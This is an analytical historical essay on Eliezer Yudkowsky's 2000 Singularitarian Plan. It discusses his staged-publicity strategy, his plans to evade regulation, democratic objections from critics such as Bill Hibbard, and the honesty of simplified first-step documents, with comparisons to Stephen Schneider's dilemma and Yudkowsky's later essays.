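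In the short term, he wanted to recruit founders, funders, writers and "genius-level programmers" through the website Slashdot and magazines such as *Mondo 2000* and *Analog*. Based on his own website, he guessed it took at least 1,000 readers to produce one helpful Singularitarian, and that an audience already comfortable with advanced technology might produce them at ten times that rate. Even at the higher rate, the 328 people on the Extropians list in 2000 would have produced about three.

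The next stage was the "Silicon Crusade", an attempt to convert Silicon Valley as a whole once a reputable organisation existed to act as a "front". Yudkowsky hoped for articles in *Wired* and for respected spokesmen such as Eric S. Raymond, a leading advocate of open-source software. He had dropped an earlier idea of contacting such people directly because most disliked hearing from strangers, so they would have to read an article, become interested and get in touch themselves.

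He wanted to address the general public only when this became necessary or when the group could withstand a public row. In his view, waiting for the row to start would give up the initiative. But if the Singularity could arrive without becoming a question of public policy, he thought "maybe we should" let it. He expected the mainstream media to notice once enough technophiles were talking about the subject. At that point, he wanted the group to move first, with a version that left out the more shocking parts.

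The sums in the Plan are for the stages of his proposed Institute, which only roughly match the stages of the campaign. He said that even the order of magnitude of these sums was a guess.

| Stage | Main audience | Institute's budget | Promotion it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short term | Founders, funders, writers, programmers | About $100,000 to $1 million, after a start-up stage costing $1,000 to $12,000 | None; volunteers write websites and articles |
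| Mid term | Silicon Valley | About $10 million | At least one paid evangelist, one or two writers, conventions |
| Long term | The general public, if necessary | About $100 million to $1 billion or more | Mass evangelism, possibly with a separate lobbying organisation |

The order of the audiences makes sense given where he expected to find the money. He had read that even charities that ask the public for small gifts typically get 80% of their income from a few large donors. He was less sure of the timetable and proposed to "wing it", because the audiences, priorities and deadlines all conflicted.

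### Support and opposition

Supporters help a project that needs money and programmers, but the premise that this help is good treats any Singularity as a success. If the first superintelligence might have the wrong goals, more supporters and fewer opponents could bring a disaster closer. Some of the opponents would also be useful, because they would look for mistakes. Yudkowsky could ignore this in 2000 because he thought almost any Singularity was better than delay, a view he gave up within a few years.

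Yudkowsky was right that hostile versions of the idea would appear. In June 1999, he had predicted that the television programme *60 Minutes* would get everything wrong and interview only people who disliked the concept. But he gave little thought to critics who might have a point. In the Plan, he expected people to object because the Singularity contradicted their moral principles or because they had picked up "reflex reactions" from *Star Trek*. Bill Joy's essay in *Wired*, which appeared about three months later, fitted neither description. A strategy of getting ahead of "negative memes" does not distinguish between a warning like Joy's and a bad television programme.

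### "Someone will"

Other people did spread the idea. Kurzweil already had a bestseller when the Plan came out. *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a June 2002 message to the SL4 list, complained that he was promoting a "sanitized" version of the idea under the same name.

If the idea will spread anyway, a promoter who spreads it does little harm, but also little good. Yudkowsky wrote in an appendix to the Plan that an action's importance depends on how much it changes the probabilities of different futures, not on how large those probabilities are. Suppose the public has a 90% chance of hearing about the Singularity within five years if his group keeps quiet, and a 95% chance if it promotes the idea. The group then makes a difference of five percentage points, whether hearing about it is good or bad.

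The group could still affect which version people heard and how soon. The argument therefore gives good reason to be careful about content, but little reason to add to the publicity unless an early friendly version changes how people respond to later hostile ones.

The phrase "someone will" rested on one of Yudkowsky's general rules of planning, which was to assume that in any large group at least one person will do the thing you are worried about. This is sensible advice about what to prepare for, but it does not show that the planner should do the thing first. His 1996 exchange on the Extropians list shows how easily preparing for something can turn into doing it first. His correspondent had suggested that he study Hitler's ideas as an example of memes that spread extremely well. Yudkowsky replied that he would not put self-righteousness into the Singularity meme in any form, "even if it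 means the meme will not survive". He then made an exception for the case where he decided that the meme would become self-righteous and spread no matter what he did. In that case, he might add enough self-righteousness to give it vitality and try to keep any other kind from infecting it.

With that exception, the rule no longer holds once its author becomes pessimistic about other people. Several groups that reason this way can each use the others as a justification, and all of them end up doing something none of them wanted.

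### First impressions

Yudkowsky gave no evidence that the first version people hear has a lasting advantage, and one of his own experiences suggests that it may not. In *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, Yudkowsky (1997) told the Extropians about a professor who had read and liked his enthusiastic essay "Staring into the Singularity". The professor was working on more efficient chickens, and he then said he might retire, since the Singularity would make all his work obsolete. Yudkowsky asked whether the work wasn't useful now, and whether feeding more people wouldn't help bring about the Singularity. The professor agreed and decided not to retire.

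Yudkowsky was baffled. Months earlier, Anders Sandberg had warned that the concept could make people passive, and Yudkowsky had thought this far-fetched. He now conceded the point and asked the list how to present the idea so that this would not happen again. The professor's first impression was friendly but led him towards the opposite of what the author wanted, and a single question was enough to change it. This is only one case, and the professor had the author there to correct him, unlike someone who read the same thing in a magazine.

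The chance to reach the general public first had gone long before. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, began a long argument on the SL4 list with his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). In a later message, he wrote that science-fiction books and films had already primed people for the dangers of AI. He thought many would be frightened once machines began to surprise them with their intelligence, and then "politicians will get excited". Yudkowsky had once suggested that the best way to publicise the Singularity would be a sequel to *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep the human race captive. Most people had come across such machines in fiction long before they heard the word "Singularity", so an early start could help only with the word itself, or with the few readers who had no settled opinion of the idea.

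Promoters may not keep control of a friendly version for long, either. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a recent essay about the belief that AI should replace humanity, takes an evolutionary view of ideologies. It focuses on why such ideas might spread whether or not they are true, and mostly sets aside what individuals intend. On this view, people drop or alter the parts of a message that do not help it spread, and a careful author's qualifications would probably be among the first to change or disappear. Yudkowsky accepted something like this when he wrote that promoters could choose their material only at the start.

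Early promotion can also create the opposition it is meant to prevent. In the Plan, Yudkowsky observed that no group yet opposed the Singularitarians' immediate purposes. He hoped this would continue, and the obvious method was to say nothing. Joy, the best-known opponent of these technologies, got much of his alarm from Kurzweil, their best-known promoter. Hibbard had read the Institute's publications closely before he called for the government to regulate AI. Promotion aimed at educated technophiles had thus produced some educated critics, though both men understood the subject better than the television audiences Yudkowsky had in mind, and neither produced the mass opposition he feared.

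### The democratic objection

The Singularity would change everyone's life and, by Yudkowsky's own account, might kill everyone. He still hoped that most people would not notice it coming and that their elected representatives would leave it alone. In August 1999, he had told the Extropians that with AI code, a worldwide computer network and a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory, "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic", adding that this was at least the idea.

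If the public did notice, Yudkowsky planned to get around its decisions. He had given up a scheme to run the final AI on computers all over the internet, chiefly because it would have exposed the project to protest and regulation. He wanted the group to be ready to move abroad, to keep copies of its work in several other countries, and to be able to switch to anonymous development. "In short, we may need to go underground", he wrote. He thought a few kinds of law might seriously inconvenience the project, but saw no need to name them.

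One objection to this is that people have a right to a say in a decision that could end their way of life, even if they would decide badly. A second, practical objection is that once a group escapes public control, nobody outside can stop it if its reasoning is wrong or its members start to serve themselves.

Hibbard made both, although he was criticising the Institute's later guidelines on Friendly AI, not the Plan. He argued that corporations would build AIs for profit and governments would build them for political and military power, whatever their researchers wanted. He thought only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could make these institutions protect everybody's interests. He accused the Institute of contempt for the democratic process and the general public, and compared it to the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. In a later message, under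 the heading "The consent of the governed", he made the point about rights, writing that anyone who respects humanity enough to want a safe Singularity for it should respect people enough to involve them and get their consent.

Yudkowsky had considered the objection in the Plan and quickly dismissed it. He wrote that keeping quiet was "probably not" possible, because it depended on nobody outside a technophile minority hearing about the Singularity, believing in it or spreading it, which he called "a pretty fragile situation". He argued that if his own group did not tell the public, someone else would, which made the ethical question of leaving "the average guy" out of humanity's victory "somewhat moot".

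This does not answer the objection. The difficulty of keeping a secret doesn't make it acceptable to keep it. The question also wasn't moot for Yudkowsky, because he still preferred to reach the Singularity without a public debate if he could. And people can know about a project without having any say in it. He prepared to evade regulation at a time when the public would know about the project and would have acted through its legislators, which is when consent matters most.

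Yudkowsky published the whole plan, including the parts about going underground, and argued that the advanced websites should not be toned down just because technophobes might read them. He also wanted the Institute to publish its accounts and staff salaries. He thought it should be easy for ordinary people to donate, partly because "It's Their Planet Too". But the plan was a 403-kilobyte document on a personal website, and few members of the public were likely to come across it.

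Elsewhere in the Plan he gave a more serious reason for keeping politics out. He held that the deepest questions about the Singularity were "ultimately, engineering questions", and that neither he nor a worldwide vote should have the power to impose an answer. If supporters could vote on an AI's goals, he asked, why not the Institute's board, or the government? He preferred to leave the decision to the engineers who would make it if less were at stake. They might make mistakes, but he thought politicising the decision would be worse. His argument assumes that only the technical part is in dispute. Engineers can say whether a bridge will stand, but other people usually decide whether to build it and how much risk the neighbours should bear. Calling the question engineering also leaves the engineers with enormous power, which still has to be justified.

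By 2003 Yudkowsky had a better version of the argument. He told Hibbard that anyone able to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it values that fairly represented all of humanity, so there was "nothing to fight over". He said the real danger was that someone would get the definitions wrong and destroy the world by accident. Voting would help only if officials could look at a design and tell whether it was safe, and he did not believe they could. He conceded that if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, with effects that governments could understand, Hibbard's worries might be a matter of ordinary politics.

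He also challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. Three days later, Hibbard offered one, while admitting that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement. Under his rule, any learning machine above a certain computing power would have to start with human happiness as its only goal, and would recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. To enforce this, governments could license projects, place inspectors in design teams and build controls into powerful chips. The rule was weak, since a machine might learn to produce happy faces without making people happy. But licences and inspections could be used to enforce a better rule, or simply to slow everyone down.

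Yudkowsky replied the same day that "there is no divine right of democracy" and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Samantha Atkins, another list member, wrote that the vast majority of Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. These complaints are reasons to doubt that voters would design a good AI, but much weaker reasons to deny them a say in whether anyone should build one, because people do not have to understand a machine to refuse a risk to their lives. If the complaints were sufficient, they would also rule out public control of nuclear weapons.

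Yudkowsky's best defence would have been that nanotechnology was about to destroy the world and there might have been no time to persuade the public. But a forecast must be very reliable to justify setting aside other people's consent, and 2010 passed without a nanotechnological war or a superintelligence. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that dramatic and confident beliefs about technology had guided his work at each stage of his career, and that the older ones had turned out to be wrong. A public debate would have given other people a chance to question the predicted date.

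Hibbard kept raising the subject. In his *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he complained that the Institute still discounted politics. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (May 2006), he asked whether the Institute meant to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce its design except through government? He did not object to spreading ideas about AI on purpose. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he said he wanted the public to understand the social issues sooner so that people could exercise democratic control. The Plan, by contrast, treated public opinion mainly as something that could help or hinder a decision its author had already made.

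### What the volunteers did

In the notice that marked much of the Plan as obsolete after July 2000, Yudkowsky did not mention the parts about memetics. He singled out the parts about the AI industry and open-source development, the technical timetable, and most of the instructions for setting up an institute. He said the old strategies would still be a valid fallback if self-improving AI proved harder than he now expected.

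The switch to a private team removed some of the reasons for the campaign. A private team needs donors and a few very good recruits, but not thousands of volunteer programmers or executives who will buy its software. It can also avoid public attention more easily.

Recruitment had some success on this smaller scale. In August 2001, Yudkowsky complained that people associated the Institute too strongly with him. He pointed out that it also involved the donors, the team working on a programming language called Flare, and Brian and Sabine Atkins.

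Publicity was more haphazard. On 28 August 2002, the evening before the World Science Fiction Convention opened in San Jose with Vernor Vinge as a guest of honour, Yudkowsky (2002) asked in *Anyone going to Worldcon?* for someone to print a few hundred of the Institute's flyers and for volunteers to hand them out, especially in the rooms where Vinge was speaking. He offered to pay for the printing himself rather than wait for the board, and apologised for the "absurd lateness" of the request. The convention offered the sort of audience he had chosen for the first stage, but it is not clear whether anyone agreed to help.

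Supporters also had a website called Singularity Action Group. In *Singularity Action Group*, the writer Gord Sellar (2003) describes coming across it while surfing the web. He knew Vinge's work and was interested in the idea, which made him an ideal reader by the standards of the Plan, but he was not persuaded. The group struck him as "slightly unhinged". He thought it underestimated both the risks and the benefits of a Singularity, and wondered how its members felt about more pressing problems such as poverty and global warming.

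By 2004, the Institute was more organised but still very poor. In the first issue of its bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004) announced that Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, had become advocacy director and would speak at conferences and write for a wider audience. Volunteers met online every Sunday, and the bulletin asked readers to tell other people about the Institute. It listed $8,600 in gifts for March and April, $7,000 of it from one donor, and monthly pledges of $280. The Institute was also trying to raise $10,000, plus matching donations, towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. The Plan had put off paid promotion until the budget reached about $10 million.

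The bulletin's most urgent project was a website called "3 Laws Unsafe", timed for the release of the film *I, Robot* that July. The Institute wanted people to ask whether Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics were a real way to make an AI moral. Emerson asked for designers, writers and people who could get the site ranked high in search results for terms related to the film. Asimov had published his laws in the 1940s, so many of the filmgoers the Institute planned to reach already knew the idea it was arguing against.

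## How much to tell newcomers: staged documents and the rule of honesty

People who first heard of the Singularity from a magazine or film were unlikely to be ready for the whole idea. In the Plan, Yudkowsky proposed giving them a short, fairly mild account and putting the rest on web pages for anyone who wanted more. He knew that leaving things out can be a way of lying, so he also gave authors a rule to keep the short account honest.

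### Future shock levels

The writer Alvin Toffler popularised the term "future shock" in 1970 for the distress people feel when too much changes too quickly. Yudkowsky turned it into a scale on a web page called *Future Shock*:

| Level | What a person at this level takes calmly | Typical people |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Technology in everyday use | Most of the public, including journalists and politicians |
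| SL1 | Virtual reality, living to 100 | Technophiles, readers of *Wired* |
| SL2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets, major genetic engineering | Science-fiction fans |
| SL3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, uploading | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| SL4 | The Singularity and minds vastly greater than human | Singularitarians |

The scale measures comfort rather than knowledge. In October 2000, a member of the Extropians list suggested that New Age believers would score high on it. Yudkowsky replied that they belonged at about SL −3, since pyramids could still impress them. He admitted that nearly everyone was using the scale to describe what fascinates people, and said he should probably revise the page to match.

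Being comfortable with an idea is also different from believing it. In *shock levels are point estimates*, a later discussion on LessWrong, a former Singularitarian claimed to be comfortable talking about any scenario, however wild, without thinking it would happen. The same commenter pointed out that the people who consider the higher levels more correct are those at the higher levels. The numbering encourages this view by making getting used to SL4 look like progress. A notice on the Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* page called the scale "a key tool of memetic engineering". It suggested that careful wording could move people up the scale, though it did not endorse any level as correct.

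In the Plan, Yudkowsky advised writers to avoid jumps of more than two levels. *Wired* readers at SL1 could therefore cope with nanotechnology and human-level AI, and science-fiction fans at SL2 could cope with the Singularity itself. He thought the general public, at SL0, might have to jump three levels, because writers could not say much about the Singularity below SL3.

He did not apply the rule consistently. He reserved concrete descriptions of SL4 for audiences at SL2 and above, but he also advised that a first article for readers at SL1 or SL2 should leave out "Powers", Vinge's name for godlike minds. Such an article could mention that nobody can predict what an enhanced intelligence would do, but not that smarter minds would create still smarter ones. A writer who needed to shock readers quickly could ignore this and ask what happens to the speed of computers once AIs do the research.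 He wanted just enough shock to make the right people read on, because shock strengthens any reaction, good or bad.

### Three kinds of document

Yudkowsky compared his method with two professional codes. Scientists should mention every possible objection to a theory, even those that follow from the reader's assumptions rather than their own. Serious journalists should present the whole idea and let the public decide, and they regard a partial account written to make a better impression as a form of lying.

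He thought an article about the Singularity could satisfy neither code, because it would be too short and the complete set of ideas would send some readers "screaming into the night". He wrote that the journalists' objection to partial accounts would have been hard to argue with in 1990, but an author in 2000 could print a web address. He argued that the "document" was now the whole set of linked pages, along with the probability that a given kind of reader would reach each one.

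A reader passes through up to three kinds of document:

1. A first-step document is a magazine article, a television interview or a web page that outsiders link to. Most of its audience has never heard of the Singularity.
2. A second-step document is a website whose address appears in the first. Its readers are interested, horrified or amused enough to look it up.
3. Third-step documents are all the other websites about the Singularity. Committed supporters read them, as do newcomers who keep following links.

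Yudkowsky classed his questions and answers about the meaning of life as a first-step document, "Staring into the Singularity" as a second-step one, and the Plan itself as a third-step one. "Staring into the Singularity" contained as much future shock as he could write at the time, and it had led the chicken researcher to think of retiring. He had not yet rewritten his own sites to fit the scheme.

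A first-step document also had to be safe to repeat in part. Writers can't expect readers to remember a whole argument when they tell their friends about it, and journalists like to quote an exciting last paragraph without the reasoning behind it. Yudkowsky had learned this "the hard way", from a sympathetic writer. He concluded that the highlights of a first-step document should not cause panic even if people repeated them in the wrong order.

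### The Ten Suggestions

On 2 January 2000, the day after he announced the Plan, Yudkowsky (2000), in *Memetics*, condensed this advice into ten mock commandments for the Extropians list. In modern English, they are:

1. Ask the audience to take the subject seriously, and do not make a show of disbelief.
2. Keep your sense of humour.
3. Use enough future shock for people to feel it, but not enough to make them run away.
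4. Do not argue on an opponent's ground or follow the script that a technophobe expects. Use future shock to break the pattern.
5. If you have strong emotions about the subject, make the audience feel them.
6. Avoid arguments that the audience has learned to reject. Offer knowledge and an end to the suffering of the poor before immortality and wealth.
7. Answer reflexive, religious-sounding objections by appealing to higher emotions, such as the quest to heal the world. Do not rail against superstition.
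8. Include web addresses, because 2,500 words cannot cover the subject.
9. Leave out the endless caveats of scientific writing, but put them on the web pages.
10. Tell the truth, and make sure that every emotion and line of thought survives the whole story.

Anders Sandberg, the Swedish transhumanist, liked the suggestions. In his reply two days later, he stressed the third, because too many transhumanists either scared people or came across as "space cadets". He added to the fifth that speakers should control their own emotions and not turn other people into mere vehicles for them. His group already had a verb for the fourth, "to squid someone". It came from a Bruce Sterling novel in which a political strategist who thinks of politics as chess finds a wet squid on the board. Sandberg also noted that the eighth and ninth suggestions meant they would all have to write the web pages, but he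 did not discuss the tenth.

Another member, Robert Bradbury, joked that limiting the shock took half the fun out of it. Yudkowsky answered that if he ever wrote real commandments, the first would be to enjoy the work but never indulge oneself at the expense of the goal.

The science writer and novelist Damien Broderick objected to the first suggestion. He often pretended to find such ideas incredible, to win the goodwill of conventional readers before suggesting that the ideas might not be mad. After decades of writing for the public, he believed that most readers would "smirk and flip the page" at a plain statement of what transhumanists took for granted. Yudkowsky asked whether Broderick had seen anyone do this, whether he had first asked them to take the subject seriously, and how many shock levels it took. Yudkowsky conceded that he couldn't answer the same questions about his own mixture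 of technology and moral quest. He also asked whether the people who flipped the page were ones he cared about or "the guys who I'd rather stayed in the dark".

### How many readers would see the whole story

Yudkowsky's figure of at least 1,000 readers for each active helper counted only people who actually read a piece, not website visits or magazine copies. He didn't estimate how many would go on to a second-step document, so the rates below are assumptions. Suppose 100,000 people read an article that includes a web address, and one in ten of those who look it up continues to a third-step document.

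| Share who look up the address | See only the article | Reach a second-step document | Reach a third-step document | Active helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 95,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 20% | 80,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 100 |

Even if one reader in five types in the address, which seems high for a printed magazine in 2000, the other four-fifths see only the simplified version. If one reader in ten describes the article to two friends, another 20,000 people hear a version that probably leaves out the address and some of the argument.

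To succeed as recruitment, the article needs only 0.1% of its readers, so it can work even if almost nobody reads further. In the early stages of the Plan, Yudkowsky cared most about the few who developed a lasting interest, though he wrote that authors could not ignore the others. Those other readers matter most for judging the method's honesty. Yudkowsky had accepted that a partial account was hard to defend before the web existed, and a reader who never looks up the address is in much the same position as readers were then.

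Yudkowsky could answer that these readers are still better off than readers in 1990, because they could check the web pages. That is a real difference, but the article itself influences whether they do. Someone who reads about clever machines curing diseases has little reason to suspect that the web pages are about the end of life as we know it. Yudkowsky seems to have wanted authors to hint that there was more to the matter, since he complained about publishers who preferred to give readers an illusion of understanding, but he did not require such hints.

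### Invariance under the whole story

Yudkowsky called his main ethical rule for first-step documents "invariance under the whole story". Under this rule, the logic and emotion in a document must still hold when the reader learns the rest of the story. An author may leave out parts for lack of space or to avoid frightening the reader, and the scale and concrete picture of events may change as the reader learns more.

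The rule includes two tests:

- A person who goes on to read the whole story should not feel that the first-step document was a lie.
- Authors must not make any statement they do not personally believe, or invoke any emotion they do not judge "fit for personal use".

The tests cover different failures. An author who says only true things, but chooses them so that readers draw a false conclusion, passes the second test and fails the first. Inventing a supporting story fails the second test, though it may pass the first if nobody ever finds out the story was invented.

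As an example, Yudkowsky compared two pictures of the world after the Singularity. In one, a group of benevolent beings, smarter than people but still on a mortal scale, works for the common good. In the other, Powers that began as AIs rebuild the Solar System molecule by molecule. He thought the two pictures involved the same benefits, risks, hopes, fears and ideals, and differed only in how much future shock they gave the reader.

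He nevertheless thought it would be wrong to describe the first picture in an article. He would fail the second test because he did not believe in that picture, and the first because readers who later found out that he planned to take the world apart would realise he had never believed what he wrote. His solution was to be vague about how the superhuman minds would help, so each reader would imagine whatever they could cope with. Those who read further would decide they had pictured it badly, not that he had deceived them.

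The example is weaker than he thought, because the two pictures do not carry the same risks. People could argue with a group of unusually clever scientists, vote against them or repair the damage from their mistakes. None of this is likely to work against beings that can dismantle planets. A reader who is neither shocked nor confused might therefore accept the argument for the Singularity at the scale of the scientists and reject it at the scale of the Powers.

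The Principles make the difference even larger. In them, Yudkowsky had accepted that humanity might share the goal of creating something better even if that creation exterminated everyone. A newcomer who had pictured kind helpers could reasonably feel deceived on reading this, however vague the article had been.

### Hard cases

The rule works well for small caveats. If an article gives 2010 as a target and leaves out the range of possible dates, a reader who later learns the range will probably not mind. But the article itself has to include any caveat that could reverse its conclusion. For example, "AI could end poverty" is a much weaker reason to support AI research if the same author thinks AI might also kill everyone.

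Yudkowsky also relied on a convention that newspaper and magazine readers are sceptical and take a flat statement as one person's opinion. He admitted that this was truer of political and moral statements than of factual ones. Many of the claims he wanted to spread were factual, such as how soon someone could build an AI and what it would be able to do.

Broderick's technique of feigning disbelief fails the second test, since the author displays an emotion he does not feel. Yet Yudkowsky argued with him only about whether it worked and never mentioned the rule of honesty. Perhaps Yudkowsky thought readers could recognise the pretence as a joke, in which case it would deceive nobody.

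**Choosing the most acceptable reason.** The sixth suggestion was to put the suffering of the poor ahead of immortality, because audiences had learned to think of eternal life as unnatural. Yudkowsky was entitled to appeal to poverty, since he did care about it and the Principles include it in a long list of evils he was working to end. But the rule of honesty does not require an author's stated reason to be the main one. A reader could think that the Singularity was chiefly an anti-poverty project, and would have to read further to learn otherwise.

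Yudkowsky expected people to react better if they felt positive about the Singularity before they learned of its apparent drawbacks. He argued that this could be a proper use of emotion, because people who value a goal can sensibly accept more risk for it. He conceded that it could also be called "leading someone down the garden path", depending on what one thought the right answer was. The author had to decide, but readers of a multi-step document could second-guess the decision.

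His one firm limit was that it would be unethical to let people become attached to the hope of "Apotheosis", his word for the best possible future, and then use that attachment to convince them there were no risks.

The limit is good, but it does not cover people who stop reading early. Putting the risks after the hopes in an article is only a choice of order, but an author who puts them on a website that 95% of readers never visit has left them out for nearly everybody. Yudkowsky's description of the later discussion is also worrying, because he said it would explain why most of the apparently negative aspects "turn out to be moot points". Even readers who persisted would therefore meet the risks mainly as objections for the author to dispose of.

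**Concealing the campaign.** In his advice on starting the campaign, Yudkowsky wrote that the address of the Singularitarian mailing list, and "even the fact that a Singularitarian group exists", belonged in second-step or third-step documents. This is hard to reconcile with the first test. Readers give less weight to an enthusiastic article if they know its author belongs to a group trying to recruit them. If they learned of the group only later, many would feel tricked, even if every sentence about technology was true.

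The literature for volunteer programmers raises a milder version of the problem. Yudkowsky wanted it to mention both the software and saving the world, with more about the software, but never to say which mattered more. He thought raising that question openly would create "an unnecessary risk". Yet elsewhere in the Plan, he wrote that the primary purpose was a Singularity. Programmers would at least see both aims, so they could ask which came first.

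### Who decides what stays the same

The main objection to the rule is that the author alone decides whether a simplified account passes. Authors already know and accept the whole story, so its conclusions no longer surprise them and they have trouble guessing how it will strike someone else. The people who read everything are no better as a check, because they liked the article enough to continue, while someone who felt deceived at the second step may leave without saying so.

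In the Principles, Yudkowsky argued that ethics is rooted in uncertainty, and that beings with human intelligence and evolved emotions can't safely trust themselves to steer the future without safeguards. Arguing against people who wanted to suppress dangerous technologies, he said he could not presume to know better than the researchers. An author who decides how much of the truth the public can bear makes the same kind of presumption.

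The best reply is that nobody can explain a complicated subject without making such decisions. A school physics teacher presents Newton's laws without relativity, and few pupils ever check, but the teacher has not lied to them. A dishonest author on the web is also easier to catch than a teacher, because one hostile reader can compare an article with the fuller pages and publish the contradictions. With 5,000 people looking up the address, somebody will probably do this.

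This reply works for plain falsehoods but less well for emphasis and mood, because a critic can't point to contradictory sentences. A correction also seldom reaches everyone who read the original. Yudkowsky himself expected busy or lazy journalists to "look no farther than the first-step documents", so outside checking would be weakest among the people most able to spread the simplified version.

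Authors could do better by giving twenty newcomers, including some likely to dislike the idea, the article and then the full account, and asking whether they felt misled. The first test is about readers' reactions, so authors would not have to guess them. Yudkowsky had demanded this sort of evidence from Broderick, but he left his own rule to the author's judgement.

A trial of this kind would not catch an honest mistake. In 2000, Yudkowsky believed that hurrying was safer, and a reader who went from an article on to the Plan and the Principles would have found the same belief at every stage. An author can follow the rule by telling the "whole story" as they understand it and still be wrong.

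### Lying, misleading and Schneider's dilemma

Philosophers usually define lying as saying something one believes to be false, typically in order to deceive. A person can mislead without lying, by saying something true that invites a false conclusion. The philosopher Jennifer Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) gives the example of a dying woman who asks whether her son is well. The speaker met him the previous day and knows that he died in an accident shortly afterwards. "I saw him yesterday and he was happy and healthy" would be true, but it would leave her believing that he is alive.

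On a traditional view, misleading is less bad than lying because listeners share responsibility for the conclusions they draw. Saul argues that misleading is generally no better than lying, since the speaker has the same aim and the victim ends up with the same false belief. Yudkowsky's rule is closer to Saul's position. Its first test rules out much misleading, because people who discover they were misled often feel lied to, and its second test rules out lies.

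His advice to be vague looks worse in this light. He expected readers to picture a milder future than the one he believed in, and the vagueness kept them calm only because they did. The method therefore depended on a false belief. He could fairly reply that nobody knew what a superhuman mind would do, so vagueness was also accurate. But this defence requires an author to say that the possibilities include very strange ones, and he wanted to leave those for later.

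Climate scientists faced a similar choice. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist who often spoke to the press, described it to the magazine *Discover* in October 1989. He said that scientists must tell the whole truth, with all its doubts and qualifications, but that they are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of disaster, and for that they need public support and media coverage. *Quote-mining Stephen Schneider* (2016) quotes him as saying next that scientists have to offer "scary scenarios" and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to find the right balance between effectiveness and honesty, and added, "I hope that means being both."

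Schneider's temptation was the opposite of Yudkowsky's. A scientist who leaves out the doubts makes the danger look greater than the evidence supports, while a promoter who saves the Powers for later makes the future look tamer. The same rule applies to both. A climatologist who describes a catastrophe without saying it is unlikely may be sincere and write only true sentences, but readers who later learn the odds will feel misled.

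Critics quoted Schneider selectively. DeSmog, a website that tracks campaigns against climate science, compares his original words with the version that the economist Julian Simon printed in 1996, in which Schneider recommends that scientists "should consider stretching the truth". In a reply published that year by the American Physical Society (APS), Schneider complained that "vested interests" kept using partial quotations to accuse him of advocating exaggeration. According to Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world*, he said that he had meant the passage about scary scenarios as a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with the media, and that critics invariably left out his hope of being both honest and effective. Schneider's critics quoted his argument without its conclusion, the reverse of what Yudkowsky had warned hostile writers would do.

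Stanford University reported a seminar in May 2001 at which Schneider asked whether a "scientific advocate" was a contradiction in terms. He said the answer would have been a resounding yes twenty years earlier, but people had since become somewhat more tolerant. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2011), in *Stephen Schneider and the ‘Double Ethical Bind’ of Climate Change*, recommends his essay "Mediarology" as a summary of his views. His practical advice there was much like Yudkowsky's. Scientists should support their short statements with longer articles and then books, so that people who wanted the qualifications could find them. But Schneider also looked for metaphors that expressed both urgency and uncertainty, so that even people who heard only one sentence would know there was some doubt. Yudkowsky's method lacks this second part, which most of his readers would have needed.

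### Yudkowsky's later views

Yudkowsky later became much more suspicious of one-sided persuasion. In his essay *The Bottom Line* (2007), he imagined the owner of a box hiring a clever arguer to persuade bidders that the box contains a diamond. The arguer first writes the conclusion at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with reasons. The reasons may be true, but they played no part in producing the conclusion, so they cannot make it more reliable.

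A companion essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, discussed a speaker who reports only the coin flips that came up heads. If a coin lands heads three times in ten flips and the speaker mentions only those three, a listener who knows about the selection can infer that the other flips were probably tails, while one who doesn't hears of three flips, all heads. The effect of a true but selective account therefore depends on whether the audience knows how the speaker selected it. A first-step document that presents hopes, postpones risks and does not mention the group behind it gives readers little chance to correct for the selection.

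In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky again warned people against trusting themselves too far. He argued that humans evolved to find good-sounding reasons for doing what benefits them, so a person who concludes that breaking an ethical rule would be best for everyone should suspect that conclusion. This gives an author a reason to keep to the rule of honesty even when, in a particular case, the public seems better off not knowing something.

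His essay *Meta-Honesty* (2018) proposed a code for difficult cases, such as lying to protect someone from a murderer. Under this code, people should not lie where a normal, highly honest person would tell the truth and, if anyone sincerely asks, should be completely honest about when they would lie. By this standard the Plan did fairly well, because Yudkowsky explained in public what he would leave out of an introductory article and why. But he put this explanation in a third-step document, which 98% to 99.9% of the readers in the example above would never reach.

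## The 2002 dispute over Kurzweil's popular version

Yudkowsky wrote his rule of honesty for people introducing the Singularity in their own words. But Ray Kurzweil had by far the largest audience, and he sincerely believed an account that Yudkowsky thought was wrong. In June 2002, Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel disagreed on the SL4 list about how much credit Kurzweil deserved. Their disagreement raised the more general question of whether people with a cause should help spread a popular account they think is false if it wins supporters.

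### Goertzel's defence

Goertzel wrote that Kurzweil was working to help people understand the Singularity. He was sure that Kurzweil did this partly from "a desire to nudge the Singularity in a better direction", one less polluted by fear and incomprehension. This can work only if public fear would make the outcome worse, perhaps by provoking a hasty ban or driving research into secrecy, and if a calmer public would make better choices.

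Goertzel was probably right about Kurzweil's motive. In his exchange with More that February, Kurzweil had objected to the phrase "the remaining human future" because it might encourage people to think they were about to lose something profound. He blamed much of the opposition to new technology on this "uninformed view". Like the Singularitarians, he was choosing words for their effect on the public.

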